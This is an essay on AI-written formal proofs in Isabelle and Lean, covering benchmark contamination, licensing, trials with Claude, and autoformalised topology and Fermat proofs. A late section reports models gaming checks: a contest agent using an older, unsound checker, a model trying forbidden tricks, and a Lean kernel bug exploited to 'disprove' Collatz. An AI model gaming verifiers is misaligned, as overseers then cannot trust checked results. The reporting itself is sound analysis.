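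Hou gives examples rather than a success rate. Isabellm proved some lemmas that Sledgehammer could not, including one about multiplying every number in a list by a constant. Its procedure for repairing failed outlines rarely worked except in trivial cases. Hou says this is partly because AI models wrote all of the program's code and struggled to implement such a complicated design.

*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) connects a general-purpose agent to Isabelle's editor. The agent can edit theory files, inspect proof states, search for facts and call Sledgehammer, and it is given a guidance file on writing idiomatic structured proofs. The team used it to formalise proofs about programming languages, some written by human experts and some by AI. *IsabeLLM* (2026), a separate project, uses the DeepSeek R1 model to write a proof and sends failed steps to Sledgehammer.

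For systems like these, the archive matters more as a library to search than as a special training set. Their models may have learned from it already, along with the rest of the public internet.

### What the scores measure

A prover can do well on PISA without planning a long argument. Magnushammer proved 59.5% of its test theorems, each with one tactic and the right facts. Xu and colleagues found that their improved Sledgehammer could prove 42.65% of the theorems in the whole archive with a single call each.

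The same team measured how much Sledgehammer contributes by training models with and without it. These are the first-attempt scores for their stronger model:

| Proof language | With improved Sledgehammer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Minilang | 69.1% | 35.5% |
| Isar | 63.9% | 40.2% |

Minilang scored 29 points higher than plain Isar, but adding Sledgehammer to Isar made up about 24 of those points. Minilang by itself lowered the score. Much of the progress on PISA therefore depends on a tool that Paulson's group first developed long before language models. The models still add something, since Sledgehammer alone proves far fewer theorems. Its score on PISA varies with the set-up, and was 25.7% when measured by Jiang and colleagues and 38.3% when measured by Mikuła and colleagues.

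Another problem is that related lemmas can be divided between the training and test sets. PISA assigns the archive's theorems to the two sets at random, so a model may train on the lemmas just before and after a test theorem in the same file, including later ones derived from that theorem. Li and colleagues removed training examples that came from the same theorem as a test example or had the same hidden claim, but this does not exclude neighbouring theorems.

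Results from Lean suggest that the effect could be large. Xu and colleagues cite ReProver, a Lean system that proved 51.2% of test theorems when theorems were split randomly between training and test sets. It proved 26.3% when the test proofs needed facts that no training proof had used. Some of that drop may reflect harder theorems, and PISA has no comparable split for measuring the effect in Isabelle.

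Baldur benefits from neighbouring lemmas more legitimately. When First and Ringer gave the smaller of their two models the preceding lines of the theory file, its score rose from 40.7% to 47.5%. An author halfway through an entry has those lines too, so the test is fair for that use. It is a poorer guide to how a prover would perform on an unfamiliar theory.

Models may also have been trained on the test proofs. Xu and colleagues started from two models, Llemma and DeepSeek-Prover. Llemma's developers had removed proofs with the same names as PISA's test theorems. After private conversations with DeepSeek-Prover's developers, the team concluded that DeepSeek-Prover's training data probably included the PISA proofs, because nobody had taken steps to exclude them. The two models still scored almost the same with Minilang, at 68.0% and 69.1%, which suggests that training on the proofs helped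 little in this case. It could help more when a larger model writes ordinary Isar, the language in which the proofs appear online. Entries published after a model's training ended would make a safer test.

### Licences

Some Isabelle users object to this use of their work. In July 2025 Paulson told the developers' mailing list that he suspected DeepSeek's chatbot of drawing on the archive's entry on ordinary differential equations. humamalhusaini (2025) complained in a reply, *DeepSeek experiment*, that most language models take in material "without regard for licensing", and urged the maintainers to reconsider Anubis, a program that blocks automated crawlers.

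The archive's entries have open-source licences, mostly BSD-style. These let anyone, including companies that train models, copy, change and sell the material, provided that copies keep the author's copyright notice. A model's output could break that condition if it reproduced a long passage from an entry without the notice. It is less clear whether the condition applies to a model that was only trained on the entry, since the licence was written for people who copy and distribute files.

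## Machine-written proofs and Paulson's demand that people can read them

In a July 2025 message, which humamalhusaini quoted in the complaint about licensing, Paulson described a small experiment with DeepSeek's free chatbot. He gave it the statement of a theorem that a shear leaves the volume of a box unchanged. A shear is a map that adds one coordinate of each point to another. The existing version of the theorem covered points written as lists of real numbers. Paulson wanted one for abstract Euclidean spaces, where a coordinate is the inner product of a point with a basis vector.

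DeepSeek's first answer was clunky and referred to something non-standard. After more prompting it produced a statement that Isabelle accepted and that Paulson thought was correct. The new version replaced the index numbers m and n with vectors, and DeepSeek added the assumption that both vectors belong to the basis. Without the assumption about n the theorem would be false, since n could be twice m and the map would then triple the volume. Isabelle would have accepted that false statement too, because it checks only that a statement is well formed until someone tries to prove it.

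Paulson recalled that the same task had once taken him most of an hour. He did not ask for the proof, which was long, and he doubted that DeepSeek could port it.

### Working with Claude

Within a year Paulson was porting whole proofs. His 2026 workshop talk *AI and Isabelle* described trials with Anthropic's model Claude and a set of tools by Hanno Becker and Dominic Mulligan. One tool lets a model edit and run proofs inside Isabelle's editor, and another does the same from the command line.

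One of the proofs he ported was of Feuerbach's theorem, which says that a certain circle through nine points of a triangle touches the triangle's inscribed circle. The HOL Light proof uses special tactics for arguing "without loss of generality". Its first lemma, about two touching circles, assumes that the first radius is no larger than the second, because the other case is symmetric. Claude did most of the translation unaided but needed hints, including the goals that HOL Light displays partway through the proof. The proof grew from 214 lines to nearly 1,500, which Paulson blamed on verbose and needless calculations. He cut it to 900, partly automatically.

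The result is still four times as long as the original, but length is a poor guide to readability here because the original is a dense list of commands. Its first lemma alone filled one of Paulson's slides.

Porting the Fair Game theorem, also called the optional stopping theorem, went much more smoothly. In its simplest form, the theorem is that a gambler in a fair game cannot improve the expected winnings by choosing when to stop, provided that there is a time limit and the choice depends only on what has happened so far. Claude ported the proof from Lean, along with two files it needed from Mathlib, in a few hours and without help. Paulson told his audience, "I have no idea whether it is correct". Isabelle had checked the proof, so the doubt was about whether the theorem it had checked was the right one. Paulson had written in 2025 that he could not read Lean code, though he could "just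 about decipher assertions", so he was not well placed to compare the Isabelle version with the original.

Paulson praised Claude's command of Isabelle's conventions. Claude chose natural names and sensible abbreviations, and wrote idiomatic structured proofs. It also replaced HOL Light's lists of real numbers with abstract Euclidean spaces, a kind of change DeepSeek had made only when prompted. But the steps were needlessly small, and some proofs ran to thousands of lines, often because Claude wrote out symmetric cases separately.

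Lean users have noticed similar faults. PreCFSG's *Quality, Elegance, Discipline*, a set of guidelines for AI-written Lean proofs, warns against overlong proofs and new definitions for trivial concepts. It also objects to "walls of have" (long runs of intermediate claims) and recommends working backwards from the goal. Paulson has spent years asking authors to state their intermediate claims, but his complaint about tiny steps suggests he would agree with part of this criticism, since a claim helps a reader only if it marks a real step in the argument.

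Claude ported Lean proofs well but needed many hints to port HOL Light proofs, which Paulson described as longer and less structured. This fits his old argument that structure makes a proof easier to translate. But models have probably seen much more Lean than HOL Light, and his trials cannot separate the two explanations.

Other trials needed more of his time. For the isoperimetric theorem, which says that a circle encloses the largest area for a given perimeter, he cancelled Claude's attempts when they went wrong, suggested how to reorganise the proof and did some parts himself. He found it much harder to prove that the Ramsey number R(3,6) is 18. This means that any group of 18 people contains three mutual acquaintances or six mutual strangers, while some groups of 17 contain neither. He did not attempt the part about 17 people, which depends on a diagram.

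### A textbook in 24 days

Paulson began his talk with Josef Urban's attempt to formalise a whole textbook. In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban (2026) used James Munkres's *Topology* and a little-known proof assistant called Megalodon. A script sent a language model the same instructions each time the model stopped, and two weeks of this cost about $100 in subscription fees. In early runs, the model sometimes formalised a special case or a stub instead of the general statement. Urban considered this dangerous because the model could later build on the simplified version as if it were the general one.

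Urban and three colleagues then repeated the experiment in Isabelle. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) reports 85,472 lines of code with 199 definitions and 806 proved results, covering all 39 sections on general topology. The work took 24 active days, and no person wrote any of the code. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote the first part and Claude Opus 4.6 the second. The Claude part would have cost $8,895 at list prices, but the team paid about $160 through a subscription.

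The team's method relied on Sledgehammer. The model first wrote a proof outline with `sorry` after every step, and Isabelle checked that the outline made sense. Sledgehammer then tried to prove all the steps in one batch. Where it failed, the model split the step into smaller ones and tried again. The method therefore tends to produce the small steps that Paulson dislikes, and nobody merged them afterwards.

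People still had to supervise. In 59 of the 129 messages they sent during the Claude part, they told the model to stop doing something, such as running uncontrolled proof searches. One of these read "please stop jumping around looking for low hanging fruit".

Paulson's own trial included Urysohn's metrisation theorem, from the same book, which gives conditions under which a topological space has a distance function that produces its topology. He pasted Munkres's text into the assistant a few lines at a time, and Bryant and colleagues report that he and Claude finished in about two and a half hours. The resulting proof has 275 lines, compared with 1,196 for the main proof in the automated version and 2,174 for Urban's in Megalodon.

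Much of the difference arises because Paulson's proof uses the topology already in Isabelle's library, whereas the automated project defined everything from scratch. In addition, ChatGPT wrote the 1,196-line proof before the team adopted its outline method.

### The case for leaving proofs unread

Paulson asked in his talk, "What do we do with our heaps of machine-generated proofs?" He considered whether mathematicians should treat them like the output of compilers, the programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions. When compilers arrived in the 1950s, people ran the code they produced without reading or editing it.

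Machine-written proofs have an advantage over compiled code. A programmer has to trust the compiler, but nobody has to trust the language model, because the kernel checks every inference it writes. Bernstein (2026) observed that people with enough confidence in proof checkers were already "happily letting LLMs write proofs". His example was a set of textbook proofs translated into HOL Light, whose checker has survived unusually intense audits. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (2025) adds that authors who supply a checked proof reduce the referee's work.

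Kevin Buzzard came close to defending unread proofs outright. He was leading a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean and needed many facts about elliptic curves. In *sloplib*, a thread on Lean's discussion forum, Buzzard (2026) suggested that AI tools could now develop this kind of theory from the literature, though the code would be poor and the proofs perhaps ten times too long. Most of Mathlib's maintainers seemed horrified by the idea of AI writing their library, and Buzzard asked what exactly the problem was.

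Later that year Claude formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. According to Anthropic, the only mathematics people wrote for it was the one-line statement of the goal. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* gives the length as 13 million lines of Lean, which would take five months to read at a line a second without a break. Instead of reading it, Buzzard compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool over it.

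Fermat's Last Theorem is the best example for the compiler analogy. It says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2, so its statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. The proof uses far more complicated definitions, but a mistake in one of them cannot change what the statement means, so a reader who checks the statement and trusts Lean can ignore the rest.

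### Whether the proof is valid

Paulson rejected the analogy, partly because he thought a language model might exploit a soundness bug, a mistake in a proof assistant that lets it accept a proof of something false. He used to take this danger less seriously. In an older mailing-list discussion with Matthias Schmalz and others, he said he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen unrealistic models and incorrect axioms spoil many.

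Then, in July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the proof contained no `sorry` but exploited a bug in how Lean's kernel handled certain types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour of his report.

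So Paulson's worry is realistic, but reading proofs is a slow way to guard against it. People scrutinise a disproof of Collatz, but they might miss the same bug if it were used to prove a plausible lemma among a thousand lines of valid steps. Rechecking the proof with an independent program would be quicker and more reliable than reading it. Readable proofs would still help somewhat, since a false intermediate claim is easier to spot when it is written out.

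Models can also cheat without finding a bug in the kernel. *Formalization and Automated Reasoning in the Age of LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) describes a contest in which four agents earned bounties for proving theorems in Megalodon. One agent found an older version of the checker that accepted proofs it should have rejected. When Urban ordered his model to finish a single theorem and do nothing else, it tried "all sorts of normally forbidden tricks". The archive has some protection against this, because it forbids `sorry` and builds every submission on its own server.

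### Whether the theorem says what its author meant

Paulson also objected that programming languages are precise, while mathematical texts contain gaps and errors. A program determines what its compiled version should do, but a textbook leaves some of its meaning for the reader to work out, so no software can confirm that a formal version is faithful to it.

The topology project shows how this goes wrong. A topology on a set X is a collection of subsets of X, called open sets, that satisfies certain conditions. The model's definition omitted the requirement that the open sets be subsets of X, so {∅, {0}, {1}, {0, 1}} counts as a topology on {0}, although 1 is not in that set.

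Bryant and colleagues found this when they reviewed the definitions and theorems by hand. They argue that none of the proved theorems is wrong, because each states its assumptions explicitly. That is convincing for a theorem that begins "let T be a topology", because the weak definition only makes the theorem apply to more collections than intended, provided that the other definitions are sound. It is less convincing for a theorem that concludes that something is a topology, because that theorem is now weaker than Munkres's.

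Some formal statements also differed from those in the book. Munkres's Lemma 23.1 describes when part of a space is connected, but the formal lemma with that number only repeats the definition of connectedness. Isabelle cannot detect the mismatch because the number is just part of the lemma's name.

The Fair Game port carries the same risk. If Claude had defined a stopping time so narrowly that only fixed dates qualified, the gambler could not decide during play when to stop, and Isabelle would accept an easy theorem about expected winnings on two given dates. There is no sign that Claude did this, but only someone who reads the definitions can rule it out.

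All of these faults are in definitions and statements, which a supporter of unread proofs could agree to check while skipping the rest. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that means reading one line. For the topology book, it means reading 199 definitions and the 195 results that correspond to numbered results in Munkres, which is a lot but far less than 85,000 lines. Paulson's argument about imprecise texts therefore supports reading the definitions and statements in a machine-written development, but it does not by itself support his conclusion that people must inspect the proofs and make them readable.

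### What else a proof is for

His remaining reason is that people "demand more from a proof than 'computer says OK'". Buzzard's reaction to the Fermat proof supports this. The Next Web reports that he accepted the result but thought it revealed nothing about mathematics. Kaliszyk, who helped produce the topology proofs, listed "'Ugly' formal proofs" among the problems still to solve.

Many mathematicians do not want to read such material. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. A month later the set theorist Asaf Karagila wrote in *Blog posts from 2026* (2026) that most people he had talked to were in no rush to read them, and that some questioned whether anyone needed to decipher the papers and Lean proofs. If people will read only proofs that are worth the effort, the ideas in machine-written proofs will stay unknown as long as the proofs are left messy.

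The topology project also has practical drawbacks. Isabelle authors normally register basic facts with the simplifier, which then applies them automatically. The project registered none, and its proofs unfold definitions by hand 8,160 times. It also defines "countable" twice, although Isabelle's library already has the same definition. Anyone who wanted to combine its theorems with the existing topology library would first have to connect the two.

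Bryant and colleagues estimate that experts could fix the definitions and compress the proofs in days. Paulson says Sledgehammer makes this cleanup easy because it can simplify what he calls "AI slop". If it can prove a claim directly, the author can delete the smaller steps that led to it. His evidence is limited, however, and in the one measured case, the proof of Feuerbach's theorem was still 900 lines long when he finished.

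### Machine-written entries in the archive

As of August 2026, the submission rules of the Archive of Formal Proofs do not mention AI. The preference for structured proofs will not keep machine-written work out, because models now write them readily. The topology project, for example, contains more than 16,000 explicitly stated intermediate claims. The duty to maintain an entry is more likely to discourage careless submissions.

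The rules also make it important to correct definitions before submission. Correcting the definition of a topology afterwards would change the meaning of nearly every theorem in the project, and the rule against substantial changes could then require a new entry.

A submission of that size would be a heavy burden for the single editor who usually reviews an entry. Eberl reported in 2025 that 98% of entries had fewer than 30,000 lines. Bryant and colleagues had to examine about 53,000 lines in detail, and sample the rest, to find the faults described above. The editors cannot guarantee such checks even for entries of ordinary size.

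The number of entries has risen only moderately so far. If the eight editors on the main site shared the work equally, each would have accepted about nine entries in 2025 and twelve in 2026 by mid-October. Rejected submissions would add to their workload. The front page of the Archive of Formal Proofs gives only titles and authors, so it doesn't show whether AI helped with the many 2026 entries by Ramos, Barros Hulak and de Queiroz, which range from the Banach–Tarski paradox to string matching.

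Lean projects have begun to ask contributors whether AI helped write their proofs. Tao (2026), in *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs*, proposed this for a project on the prime number theorem and suggested that contributors also name the tools they used. One of his reasons was that future AI developers could then distinguish human from machine-written code in their training data. The archive could record the same information alongside each entry's authors and topics. Without it, researchers who train models on the archive will find it increasingly hard to tell which proofs were written by people and which by earlier models.
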